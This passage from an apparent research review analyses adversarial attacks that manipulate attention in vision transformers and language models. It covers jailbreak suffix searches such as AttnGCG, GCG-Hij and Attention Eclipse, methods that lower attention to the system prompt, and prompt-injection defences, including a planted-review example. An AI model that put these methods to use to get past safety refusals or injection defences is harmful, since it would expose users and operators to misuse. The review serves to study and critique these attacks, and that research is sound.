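| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

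With the ResNet-101 backbone, the attention loss alone did as much damage as both losses together, although it contained no information about the detector's output. But with smaller patches on the standard ResNet-50 version, the attention loss alone did no better than the output loss (38.14 against 37.74, and 42.19 against 42.08), and with the smallest patch on the finer ResNet-50 version, it did clearly worse (32.60 against 27.69). Adding the attention loss to the output loss strengthened the attack in all twelve combinations of model and patch size.

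Lovisotto and colleagues also restored the targeted token to its clean state and left the rest of the attacked input unchanged. For the ResNet-101 model, this raised mAP from 2.07 to 48.85. For a patch made with the output loss alone, the same replacement raised mAP only from 31.76 to 33.35. The attention loss had therefore concentrated nearly all the damage in one token. However, the clean token restores both the original key and the original value, so this test does not separate the effect of the changed attention weights from the effect of the changed value.

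### Deformable attention

Many later detectors use deformable attention, in which the model predicts a few locations for each query to read, often four per head and image scale, and a weight for each location. It computes both with linear maps of the query's own vector. Because the model never computes dot products between queries and keys, a patch can't attract attention by having a key that scores highly with every query.

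Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, confirmed that an attack modelled mainly on Attention-Fool had little effect on such a detector, even with larger patches. They attacked the predicted locations instead. Their loss is the squared distance between the locations that queries point to and a place the attacker has chosen, summed over queries, heads and layers:

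$$L_{\text{in}} \propto \sum_{l,h,q,k} \big(p_q + \Delta p_{lhqk} - t_k\big)^2$$

Here p is the query's reference point, Δp is a predicted offset and t is the attacker's target. A second term raises the logits of the predicted points. Adding the same amount to all of a query's logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the attack's effect probably comes mostly from the term on the locations.

An attack can therefore use two patches. A source patch steers the pointers towards a target patch, which carries noise that raises the detector's training loss. Alam and colleagues optimised the patches on 360 images and tested them on 40 others. The pair reduced average precision on Deformable DETR to 0%. On a seven-camera pedestrian detector, patches covering about 0.1% of the total view also reduced detection accuracy to 0%, and the attack could work with the source and target patches in different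 cameras' views. Patches that only moved the pointers, without using the detector's loss, had to be larger to do comparable damage.

### AFOG and attacks on encoder attention

In 2025, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, introduced an attack called AFOG, whose name suggests that it belongs to the same family. AFOG's "attention" is a mask over the image. It multiplies the noise P at every pixel by a learned number M, and clips the result to the allowed range:

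$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi(x + M \odot P)$$

AFOG learns both M and P from a loss on the detector's boxes and class labels. The loss does not include the model's attention weights or logits, and AFOG does not use them to decide where to place the noise, so it is neither attention-targeting nor attention-guided in the sense used here. It also works on detectors without attention, cutting the mAP of SSD-300, a CNN, from 76.11 to 0.50. The mask made AFOG 15.1% more effective on average across the transformer detectors.

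AFOG disturbs the model's attention as a side effect. Yahn and colleagues plotted the attention of DETR's last encoder layer during an attack and saw the link between one point on an elephant and the rest of the animal disappear within eight steps. In two examples where the attack failed, such links remained.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) makes this side effect the objective. It uses faint noise over the whole image instead of a patch, and its loss includes only the last encoder layer's attention logits at tokens inside detected objects. For each of these tokens, the attack computes a corrupted target from the clean image, then adjusts the noise to bring the actual logits closer to it. One target makes all logits equal, another reverses their order, a third shuffles them at random, and a fourth moves the peak to the least-attended token.

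On the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard detection dataset, the attack with equal logits as its target cut the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 0.97. AFOG cut it to 4.1 with the same noise limit and number of steps. All four targets brought mAP below 3, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. The attack also works on the weights in deformable attention, which the DINO detector uses. With a large Swin backbone, DINO's mAP fell from 56.8 to 1.44 when the target was the reversed order, compared with 7.3 under AFOG. The margin over AFOG is often smaller. With equal logits as the target, the attack left DINO at 11.56 with a billion-parameter EVA backbone, compared with 12.2 under AFOG, and it was slightly weaker than AFOG with a ConvNeXt backbone.

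Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself, but their evidence doesn't quite establish that. Noise can change the last layer's logits only by changing the layer's input vectors, which also produce the values. Four very different targets could all succeed because each forces the noise to damage those vectors. Random noise is a weak control for this. A stronger control would use noise of the same size, optimised to disturb the values while leaving the logits unchanged.

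The study gives the cleanest test of whether a loss should act before or after the softmax. With everything else unchanged, a loss aiming for equal attention left mAP at 0.97 when applied to the logits and 7.96 when applied to the weights. A loss aiming to reverse the order of attention left it at 1.28 and 7.45, respectively. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a uniformly smaller gradient cannot explain the gap. The softmax must also make the gradient's direction less useful, presumably because tokens that already have large weights dominate the gradient.

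### Attacking an image encoder without labels

A loss on attention needs no label, which makes it attractive against encoders that serve many applications. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked ViTs trained as classifiers, the image encoder of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and DINOv2, a general image encoder unrelated to the DINO detector. Their loss multiplies each attention weight in the last layer by its value on the clean image and sums the products:

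$$L_{\text{atn}} \propto \sum_{h}\sum_{i,j} \alpha^{\text{clean}}_{hij}\,\alpha^{\text{adv}}_{hij}$$

The attacker minimises this sum. Attention weights are never negative, so the sum reaches zero only if the two patterns are orthogonal, meaning that the new attention gives zero weight to every token that had weight in the old attention. The attacker does not choose a particular token to receive the attention.

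Silva and colleagues compared this loss with one that pushes the encoder's output vector, or embedding, away from its clean value. Which worked better depended on the task:

| Task and measure | No attack | Attention loss | Embedding loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 (success rate, %) | – | 86.4 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Captioning (similarity to human captions) | 1.291 | 0.079 | 0.194 | 0.072 |
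| Segmentation, small DINOv2 (overlap with true regions) | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Depth estimation, small DINOv2 (error) | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

Silva and colleagues explain that captions, segmentation and depth depend on relations between parts of the image, while a class label depends on its overall representation. Another explanation is that the loss leaves out the class token, both as a query and as a key, and acts only on the last layer, where attention between image patches can no longer affect the class token. The 86.4% success rate on classification must therefore come from changes the noise caused in earlier layers or in the class token's own attention, neither of which the loss rewards directly.

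The attacks depended heavily on access to the encoder. Noise generated using CLIP barely affected two other image-text models, with success rates of about 2% to 11% on the strictest retrieval measure.

### Changing the label and its explanation

Attention also feeds into the heatmaps that people use to check why a classifier chose its label. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, introduced A-SAGE, an attack that aims to change both the label and the heatmap. It combines three losses. The first lowers the model's confidence in the true label. The second raises the entropy of the attention weights,

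$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log_2 \alpha_{ij}$$

averaged over all queries, heads and layers. Entropy is highest when attention is uniform, so this term scatters attention, whereas Attention-Fool gathers it on one patch. The third loss acts on the explanation. It takes the image patches that mattered most on the clean image, lowers their relevance and raises that of the background.

The third loss acts on a relevance heatmap, although the abstract describes the result as a false "attention map". The heatmap comes from AttnLRP, which traces a label's score back through the whole network, including the values and the feed-forward layers. Changing it is therefore different from changing raw attention weights.

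Zheng and colleagues found that the similarity between heatmaps before and after the attack clustered around zero, so the original explanation was gone. It is less certain that a convincing false one replaced it. The evidence for this is a set of examples, such as an espresso that one model labelled "eggnog" while its heatmap highlighted the froth. The loss has no term that measures how well the heatmap fits the wrong label. The published algorithm also uses the true label to compute the heatmap during the attack, while a user would normally want an explanation of the label the model gave.

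A-SAGE also fools models that the attacker cannot inspect. Noise made on CaiT-S, another vision transformer, changed the label on 79.4% of images for ViT-B and 49.7% for ResNet-50. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 16.7% and 40.4%. But the advantage depends on the source model. When the noise was made on ViT-B, A-SAGE fooled DeiT-B 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for FDAP, an earlier attack.

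With a version of DeiT-B as the source, the attention term accounts for only a small part of A-SAGE's lead over earlier attacks. Across eight vision transformers, including the source, the classification loss alone reached an average success rate of 75.97%, while no earlier attack in the comparison averaged much above 65%. Adding the entropy term raised the 75.97% to 79.92%, and adding the heatmap term as well raised it to 83.01%.

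## Attention losses in the search for jailbreak suffixes

An attacker can manipulate attention over an image by making small changes to pixel values, but a text attack has to choose whole tokens. GCG uses gradients to rank token swaps, then checks the exact loss. Both steps work for any loss that depends smoothly on the input vectors. Attention weights do, so the attacker can add an attention term to the output-likelihood loss without changing the rest of the method.

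To compute the likelihood loss, GCG runs the model on the prompt followed by the target affirmative opening. Each run also produces the attention weights from the words of that opening to the suffix, so these weights are available even while the model still refuses the request.

### AttnGCG

Wang and colleagues used these weights in AttnGCG. Write O for the tokens of the target opening, S for the suffix tokens and α for the attention weights in the model's last layer. The attention score is the average weight from a token in O to a token in S, and the search lowers a weighted sum of two terms:

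$$s = \frac{1}{|O|\,|S|}\sum_{i \in O}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad L = -\,w_t \log p(y \mid x) - w_a\, s$$

The score is the suffix's attention mass divided by the number of suffix tokens. For a 20-token suffix, the score cannot exceed 0.05, so the attention term needs a much larger weight than the likelihood term to have any influence.

This loss acts on the weights after the softmax, which made attacks on images weaker. This should matter less in text, because GCG uses the gradient only to select candidate swaps and then chooses among them by their exact loss. The set O also excludes the last position of the prompt, where a language model predicts the first word of its answer. In the last layer, attention at one position cannot affect the prediction at another, so the attention term does not directly reward a suffix for influencing that first word.

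AttnGCG, which adds an attention term to the loss, shifted attention somewhat further than plain GCG did. The average attention score of the request fell from 0.0584 at the start of the search to 0.0456 with GCG and 0.0417 with AttnGCG. GCG therefore produced about three quarters of AttnGCG's reduction without an attention term.

Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 randomly chosen requests from the 520 harmful ones in AdvBench. The table gives success rates in per cent, first by GPT-4's judgement and then by a search for refusal phrases.

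| Model | GCG, GPT-4 | AttnGCG, GPT-4 | GCG, phrases | AttnGCG, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 48 | 58 | 51 | 60 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 47 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42 | 45 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2B | 73 | 81 | 93 | 95 |
| Gemma-7B | 63 | 75 | 90 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 94 | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83 | 89 | 93 | 98 |
| Average | 64.3 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 78.0 |

Only one of the seven models in this test, Mistral-7B, had a system prompt. One proposed explanation for the gains, that the suffix draws attention away from the system prompt, therefore can't account for any gains on the other six. In a separate, longer test with Llama-2's standard safety prompt, the average gain on the three Llama models was 4.6 points, close to the 5.7 points without it.

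### What a gain of a few points means

As judged by GPT-4, the gains range from 1 to 12 points. With 100 requests, each difference has a standard error of 3 to 7 points if the two attacks' results are independent. Even the largest gain, on Gemma-7B, is then less than two standard errors. Both attacks were tested on the same requests, so comparing them request by request could be more precise, but this can't be done from the totals alone.

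The average gain of 6.3 points is better supported, with a standard error of about 2.3. All seven models showed a gain, which would happen about once in 128 times if the attention term made no difference. Both calculations treat the models as independent, although the models were tested on the same requests and some belong to the same family.

Tuning is another concern. Wang and colleagues tried six weights for the attention term on Gemma-7B, and success ranged from 64% to 75%. The 75% in the table is the best of the six, and their average is 69.8%. Plain GCG, which has no such weight to tune, reached 63%. The attacks also ran for the same number of steps rather than the same time, and on Llama-2-Chat-7B the attention term lengthened each step from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds.

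Published results for plain GCG vary far more than this. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five reported success rates for GCG on AdvBench and Llama-2-7B, from 23.7% to 88%. It attributes the spread to the randomness of the search, though the studies may also have used different judges and settings. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better unless the same team ran both under the same conditions, and even then one run of each may not be enough.

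### Keyword judges and model judges

A keyword judge looks for refusal phrases in the first words of a reply and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It therefore also counts replies that agree at first and then refuse or wander off topic. The GPT-4 judge in the AttnGCG study receives both the request and the reply, and decides whether the reply clearly does what the request asked.

For plain GCG, the success rates from the keyword judge and the GPT-4 judge differ by about 10 points on average, but by only 0 to 3 points on the Llama-2 models and by 27 on Gemma-7B. Most Gemma-7B replies already lacked refusal phrases, so AttnGCG could raise the keyword rate only slightly. That rate rose by 2 points, while the GPT-4 rate rose by 12. The extra successes came mainly from replies that carried out the request, which a keyword judge cannot detect.

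A keyword judge can also show progress where there may be none. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) added random exploration to GCG's choice of tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, their better setting raised the attack success rate judged by keywords from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the rate judged by GPT-4o stayed the same within the margin of error. For plain GCG on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the keyword rate was 93.3% and the GPT-4o rate was 62.6%.

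On GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the keyword method failed because the reasoning rarely contained the usual refusal phrases. With GPT-4o as the judge, plain GCG's success rate on this model was 4.0%. Tan and colleagues used a relatively small search, so a longer one might succeed more often.

In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stopped each search as soon as GPT-4 judged a reply harmful, then checked the results by hand. They found that GPT-4 could accept marginal replies as harmful, which ended the search too early. Using a model as the judge during a search can therefore lower an attack's final score as well as inflate it.

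### One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix works on many requests, so an attacker does not need to run a new search for each one. Wang and colleagues optimised one suffix per model on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. The average success rate, as classified by GPT-4, rose from 80.3% with GCG to 91.7% with AttnGCG. The largest gain was on Llama-3-8B, from 55% to 79%.

These rates are surprisingly higher than those for suffixes tailored to a single request, because Wang and colleagues ran each universal search ten times and kept the suffix that did best on the training requests. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, plain GCG's tailored suffixes failed on 52% of requests, while its one universal suffix failed on 13%. Since suffixes that work on most requests exist, many of the failures in the direct test must have occurred because the search didn't find one.

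The selection also makes the gain harder to judge. Each rate describes a single suffix, so testing that suffix on 100 requests shows how well it works but not how much the result of another run would differ. Suffixes vary greatly in how well they work. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised on one request, and combined them with 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

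Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for what the strongest suffixes had in common. They focused on the chat-template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer, because experiments that blocked attention had suggested that suffixes act through these tokens. For each suffix, they measured its share of the attention output at the last of these tokens, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. This share had a rank correlation of 0.55 in layer 20 with the fraction of requests for which the suffix worked, but no correlation in the first and last layers.

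Their attack, GCG-Hij, rewards attention from the template tokens T to the suffix S. It adds up the attention weights over all heads in most of the layers, leaving out a few at each end:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha^{lh}_{ij}$$

Here λ sets the strength of the attention term. Unlike AttnGCG's loss, this one covers the position that predicts the first word of the answer, and it applies to the middle layers, where the correlation was strongest. It uses only the attention weights, so it does not directly reward longer value vectors.

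Ben-Tov and colleagues ran GCG and GCG-Hij on ten requests, with three random seeds for each, and tested every suffix on many unseen requests. They judged the replies with a classifier trained to grade harmful answers. The table gives the average percentage of requests on which a suffix worked, with the published margins.

| Model | GCG | GCG-Hij |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2 ± 2.1 | 20.9 ± 2.9 |
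| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 9.5 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 ± 3.1 | 38.6 ± 2.8 |

If the margins are standard errors, the gains on Gemma2 and Llama-3.1 are nearly three standard errors and the gain on Qwen2.5 is less than one. These rates are far below AttnGCG's 91.7% because they average over all the suffixes instead of taking the best of ten runs, and because each search used one request instead of 25. Ben-Tov and colleagues also chose λ on separate requests, which avoids the tuning problem in the AttnGCG results.

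The usual way to make a universal suffix is to optimise it on several requests at once, which takes as much compute as a separate search for each. With the same compute, at least one of the ten GCG-Hij suffixes beat the jointly optimised suffix in all three trials on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and in two of three on Gemma2. At least one of plain GCG's ten suffixes did so in two trials on Llama-3.1, all three on Qwen2.5 and none on Gemma2, so part of the advantage comes from having ten suffixes to choose from.

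Changing the starting point of the search can also make suffixes more universal, without an attention loss. When Ben-Tov and colleagues kept GCG's loss but started from a handwritten jailbreak, they mostly got similar gains. The resulting suffixes influenced the template tokens more than plain GCG suffixes did, but less than GCG-Hij suffixes did. Similarly, in the AttnGCG study, starting from prompts made by another attack, AutoDAN, raised plain GCG's success rate on Llama-2-Chat-7B from 48% to 86%, and adding the attention term raised it to 91%.

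### Attention between parts of the prompt

A third attack changes attention within the prompt itself. In *Attention Eclipse* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker splits a request into a harmful part and a rewritten part that looks harmless. The loss is built from the total attention that one group of tokens P pays to another group R, summed over all layers and heads:

$$A(P \to R) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in R} \alpha^{lh}_{ij}$$

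One set of added tokens raises the attention from the harmless-looking part to the harmful part, so that the model still connects them. Another set lowers the attention from the adversarial suffix to the harmful part. Zaree and colleagues call this reduction camouflage.

This can look like the reverse of AttnGCG, but the two losses concern different pairs of tokens:

| Attack | Attention from | Attention to | Change sought | Layers |
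|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | Target answer | Suffix | More | Last |
| GCG-Hij | Chat template | Suffix | More | Most |
| Attention Eclipse | Harmless-looking part | Harmful part | More | All |
| Attention Eclipse | Suffix | Harmful part | Less | All |

Attention weights sum to 1 separately for each attending position, so the answer can attend more to the suffix while the suffix attends less to the harmful part. These two changes could reinforce each other. If the suffix attends less to the harmful part, its value vectors may carry less harmful content to the answer, and an answer that draws mostly on the suffix would then have fewer cues for a refusal. This might explain why both attacks work, but neither study tested the two losses together.

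With GPT-4 as the judge, Attention Eclipse raised GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 67.9% to 91.2% on Llama-2-7B and from 61.0% to 79.8% on Llama-3-8B. It also strengthened attacks that do not use GCG. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of AutoDAN rose from 30.4% to 58.5%, and that of ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and nests them in other tasks, rose from 51.2% to 76.9%.

Much of the gain over GCG seems to come from starting the search with tokens already optimised on easier prompts, which the 91.2% success rate depends on. With a random start, success on Llama-2-7B was 71.2%, only 3.3 points above plain GCG, and each successful prompt took about as long to find (673 seconds, compared with 665). The attack also used 75% more adversarial tokens than GCG.

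Zaree and colleagues tested the components on 100 requests. Plain GCG succeeded on 67% of them. Splitting the request and adding only the connecting tokens gave 84%, adding only the camouflage tokens gave 82%, and using both gave 90%. They did not test GCG on a split request without attention tokens, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from splitting the request. They also did not test the same number of extra tokens optimised with the output loss alone.

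Better evidence for the camouflage loss comes from a case study that reversed its direction. Tokens that lowered the suffix's attention to the harmful part produced a jailbreak within two iterations, while tokens that raised that attention left the output loss flat. This comparison controls for the number of tokens and for the rewriting, but it covers only one prompt.

### Later tests

AttnGCG has done less well in later comparisons than in the original 2024 results. Jeong and colleagues compared the attacks on 50 requests and six models, using the GPT-4 judge followed by a manual check. The table gives success rates as percentages.

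| Model | GCG | AttnGCG | GCG-Hij |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 42 | 76 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58 | 20 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 58 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 94 | 84 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80 | 88 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 | 68 | 68 | 82 |
| Average | 66.7 | 61.7 | 78.0 |

AttnGCG did worse than plain GCG on both Llama-2 models, where the original study had found gains of 10 and 4 points. The drop of 38 points on Llama-2-13B is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests. The weight of the attention term or another setting may have been wrong for this test, since researchers proposing a new attack have less reason to tune the old ones. GCG-Hij's average gain of 11.3 points is about three standard errors and was measured by a team that did not design the method, so its loss has better support than AttnGCG's. Most of that gain is on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5.

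The position of the added tokens also matters. Jeong and colleagues' SlotGCG attack inserts a trial token at every possible place in the request, measures how much attention each receives from the chat-template tokens, and puts more adversarial tokens where that attention is high. This placement raised average success from 66.7% to 80.0% for GCG, from 61.7% to 83.3% for AttnGCG and from 78.0% to 84.3% for GCG-Hij. (The published average for AttnGCG is 86.3%, but the six rates it summarizes average 83.3%.) AttnGCG thus overtook plain GCG and came within one percentage point of GCG-Hij, so a ranking of attacks based on suffixes may not hold when the tokens are placed elsewhere.

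*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design attack algorithms, compared 33 existing methods at equal compute. The methods had to make five models output ten random tokens and were scored on the remaining output-likelihood loss, where lower is better. With default settings, AttnGCG averaged 3.76 and GCG 4.43. After 100 rounds of automatic tuning for each method, AttnGCG improved only to 3.68, while GCG reached 3.26. Tuning GCG lowered its loss more than adding an attention term.

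This task involved no harmful request, so there was no refusal to overcome. AttnGCG's lead with default settings suggests that an attention term can help the search even when there are no safety instructions to draw attention away from, but it does not show which method would produce more jailbreaks.

Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards. The newest in the direct comparisons of attention losses, Llama-3.1, Gemma2 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. *Claudini* also used the 33 methods as baselines against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a more recent OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best baseline was I-GCG, a GCG variant without an attention loss, which got 47.5% of 40 harmful requests past the classifier.

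## Choosing which attention heads to target

An attacker who adds attention to a loss has to decide which heads to include. AttnGCG uses the last layer, GCG-Hij uses most layers and Attention Eclipse uses all of them, and all three treat the heads within a layer as equally important. But many of the 1,024 heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads may not affect whether it refuses a request or follows an injected instruction. Three other attacks therefore score the heads first. One ranks them by their attention to the system prompt, another by how strongly their attention affects the probability of the attacker's target text, and the third by how closely their attention tracks the attack's success.

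Srivastava and Panda set out the case for being selective. If a loss averages some attention score A over N heads, its gradient has one part from the K chosen heads and another from the rest:

$$\nabla L_{\text{all}} = \frac{K}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{chosen}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h\,\notin\,\text{chosen}} \nabla A_h$$

With K = 20 and N = 1,024, the useful part shrinks to about 2% of its size. This would do little harm on its own, because the optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient at each step. The other 1,004 heads are the larger problem. If their gradients were as large as those of the chosen heads but pointed in unrelated directions, they would add up to about 32 times the size of one head's gradient. The 20 chosen heads could contribute at most 20 times that size, and only if their gradients all pointed the same way.

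### Attention on the system prompt

Srivastava and Panda's Attention Redistribution Attack ranks heads by how much they attend to the system prompt while the model writes its answer. The Safety Attention Score of head h in layer l is the attention mass on the system prompt S, averaged over the output positions O:

$$\text{SAS}^{lh} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha^{lh}_{ij}$$

A head with a score of 1 attends only to the system prompt, and a head with a score of 0 ignores it. The attack averages each head's score over a set of harmful requests and picks the three highest-ranking layers. It then searches for five tokens that lower the score in those layers when placed between the system prompt and the request. The competition formula explains why added tokens can lower the score. The loss function has no term for the model's output, so the attacker relies only on reduced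 attention to the system prompt to produce compliance.

The search also differs from GCG's in that each added position starts as a mixture of all the vectors in the vocabulary. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture while the attack gradually sharpens it, until one token dominates. The resulting tokens are unrelated fragments of words and code in several scripts. Srivastava and Panda expect filters that look for improbable text to miss these tokens, but they did not test this, and such text would normally be very improbable.

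They first compared five versions of the attack on ten requests. Three versions used a loss on attention alone. One of these applied the loss to all heads and added ten tokens, while the other two added five. For these three, the table gives the average fall in attention to the system prompt and then the number of requests on which the model switched from refusing to complying.

| Model | All heads | Three layers | Top 20 heads |
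|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.9%, 0 of 10 | 63.2%, 3 of 10 | 61.0%, 3 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.1%, 5 of 10 | 82.5%, 4 of 10 | 80.5%, 5 of 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.5%, 2 of 10 | 52.0%, 0 of 10 | 54.5%, 0 of 10 |

Only Llama-3-8B shows the expected dilution. On Mistral-7B the three versions did about equally well, and on Gemma-2-9B the loss over all heads did best, although its extra tokens may have helped. Ten requests are too few to tell the success rates apart, but the gap in attention on Llama-3-8B is large.

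For the main test, Srivastava and Panda ran the three-layer version on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The last column of the table comes from a separate run on 50 requests without an attack.

| Model | Average fall in attention to the system prompt | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval | Refusals without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.4% | 36% | 29.5–42.9% | 39 of 50 |
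| Llama-3-8B | 59.6% | 30% | 23.8–36.7% | 49 of 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.8% | 1% | 0.1–3.6% | 50 of 50 |

The success rate is the share of all 200 requests, including any the model would have answered anyway, that switched from refusal to compliance. Mistral-7B complied with about a fifth of the smaller set without the attack. If it complied at the same rate on the 200, the attack overturned nearly half of its refusals.

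On Llama-3-8B, all 60 successes came from requests where attention to the system prompt fell by more than 55%, and success rose sharply when the drop exceeded 70%. On Gemma-2-9B, success stayed near zero however far attention fell, with a maximum drop of 80% on a single request. A large drop in attention to the system prompt therefore doesn't overturn refusals in every model.

### What the head maps show

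Srivastava and Panda attribute Gemma's resistance to how its high-scoring heads are spread across layers. In Llama-3-8B, 9 of the top 20 heads are in the first layer. Mistral-7B's top 20 are spread over 12 layers and Gemma-2-9B's over 14. If D layers contributed equally to safety and an attack silenced d of them, a fraction (D − d)/D of the safety contribution would remain, so a model with more widely spread heads should resist better.

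The published scores don't fit this account well. With three layers attacked, the formula leaves 79% for Gemma's 14 layers and 75% for Mistral's 12, a difference too small to explain success rates of 1% and 36%. The layers don't contribute equally, so a better measure is the share of the top 20 heads' total score that lies in the three leading layers. That share is 71% in Llama-3-8B, 46% in Mistral-7B and 41% in Gemma-2-9B. Mistral is much closer to Gemma than to Llama on this measure, yet it was the easiest of the three to attack. Srivastava and Panda acknowledge that three models cannot establish a causal relationship, since the models also differ in their safety training, tokenizers and training data. The models that refused more often without an attack were also harder to attack, so Gemma's safety training may be stronger.

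The score is also weak evidence of a head's role in safety. A head that spread its attention evenly would have a score equal to the system prompt's share of the tokens, so a longer system prompt would raise it. The score also includes any attention sink on the first token. First-layer heads compute their queries and keys from individual tokens and, in these models, their positions, before attention has combined the tokens into phrases. A high score there can reflect a preference for certain tokens or distances, but not an understanding of the instruction. Comparing the scores with those for a system prompt of the same length without safety instructions would help identify the heads that respond to the safety content.

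### Removing heads and redirecting them

Srivastava and Panda also removed the top-ranked heads to see whether the models would still refuse. They set the outputs of the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 heads to zero and ran 50 requests without adversarial tokens. At most one of Mistral-7B's 39 refusals and one of Llama-3-8B's 49 turned into compliance, and none of Gemma-2-9B's 50 did. Zeroing 20 random heads from outside the top group changed no refusals.

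Redirecting a head's attention may work as an attack where removing the head fails. Other heads and the feed-forward layers can compensate for a removed head. A redirected head still writes to the residual stream, but its output now comes from the attacker's tokens, and later layers cannot detect which tokens the head attended to.

Chance cannot explain the gap, because with one change in 39 refusals, the true rate for Mistral-7B could plausibly be as high as 13%, still far below 36%. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The attack targeted three whole layers, or 96 heads in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, while the ablation removed at most 20 heads. The two sets may not overlap much, since Mistral's three leading layers contain only 8 of its top 20 heads.

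The small test on ten requests partly answers this objection. With a loss on only the top 20 heads, the attack still overturned five refusals in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-3-8B. But the tokens can also affect heads outside the loss, because all 1,024 heads can attend to the five new tokens, and these tokens change the vectors of the request that follows them. On Mistral-7B, a version that rewarded only a compliant output, with no attention term, overturned four refusals out of ten. Srivastava and Panda did not test five random tokens, so some of the successes may come simply from having odd text between the system prompt and the request.

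A cleaner comparison would zero all 96 heads in the attacked layers and, separately, redirect the top 20 heads by editing their attention weights rather than adding tokens. The conclusion would be much stronger if zeroing the heads left refusals intact and redirecting them removed refusals.

Srivastava and Panda ranked the heads on the same 200 requests they used for the main test. This is probably a minor problem, because the ranking averages over all the requests and doesn't use the model's success or failure on any of them. Reusing the requests also can't explain why the ablation failed, since the ablation used the same ranking.

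The choice of judge matters more. The experiments used a keyword judge, which can inflate the success rate because it also counts incoherent or off-topic replies as compliance, though Srivastava and Panda argue that it cannot. The attack draws attention to meaningless tokens, which could well produce such replies. The ablated models nearly always still refused in recognisable phrases, so this error would raise the attack's success rate but not the ablation's.

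The ablation does support the narrower claim that these three models can each refuse without their top 20 heads. It remains uncertain whether redirecting those heads is enough to stop a refusal.

### Defences against prompt injection through training

The second way to choose heads comes from an attack on prompt injection defences. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) illustrates prompt injection with a restaurant owner who posts a review containing an instruction to print the restaurant's name. A model that reads the reviews may then recommend the restaurant.

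StruQ and SecAlign both train the model to ignore such instructions. StruQ reserves special delimiter tokens to separate the user's instruction from the data, and fine-tunes a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. Some training examples are ordinary tasks, and others have an extra instruction hidden in the data, which the model learns to ignore. A filter removes the delimiter tokens from incoming data so that an attacker cannot fake the boundary.

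SecAlign keeps the delimiters and the filter but starts with a model that already follows instructions. Each training example contains an injection and two possible answers, one to the user's instruction and one to the injected instruction. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. StruQ, by contrast, trains the model only on the desired answers.

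Both defences work well against injections written by hand. *TopicAttack* (2025) reports that plain injected instructions succeeded 53.6% of the time against undefended Llama-3-8B, 3.3% against the StruQ version and 0.1% against the SecAlign version. On Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded 0.1% of the time against StruQ and 2.8% against SecAlign. Attacks that optimise the injected text are harder to stop. *SecAlign* (2024) reports that StruQ fails more than half the time against such an attack, while SecAlign holds the strongest injection tested on Llama-3-8B to an 8% success rate.

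### How much GCG's gradients help

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) argue in *May I have your Attention?* that SecAlign appears strong partly because GCG is weak. They compared GCG with a search that was identical except that it proposed token swaps at random instead of by gradient. Both searches started from the same tokens on each of 50 examples and optimized for the same target text.

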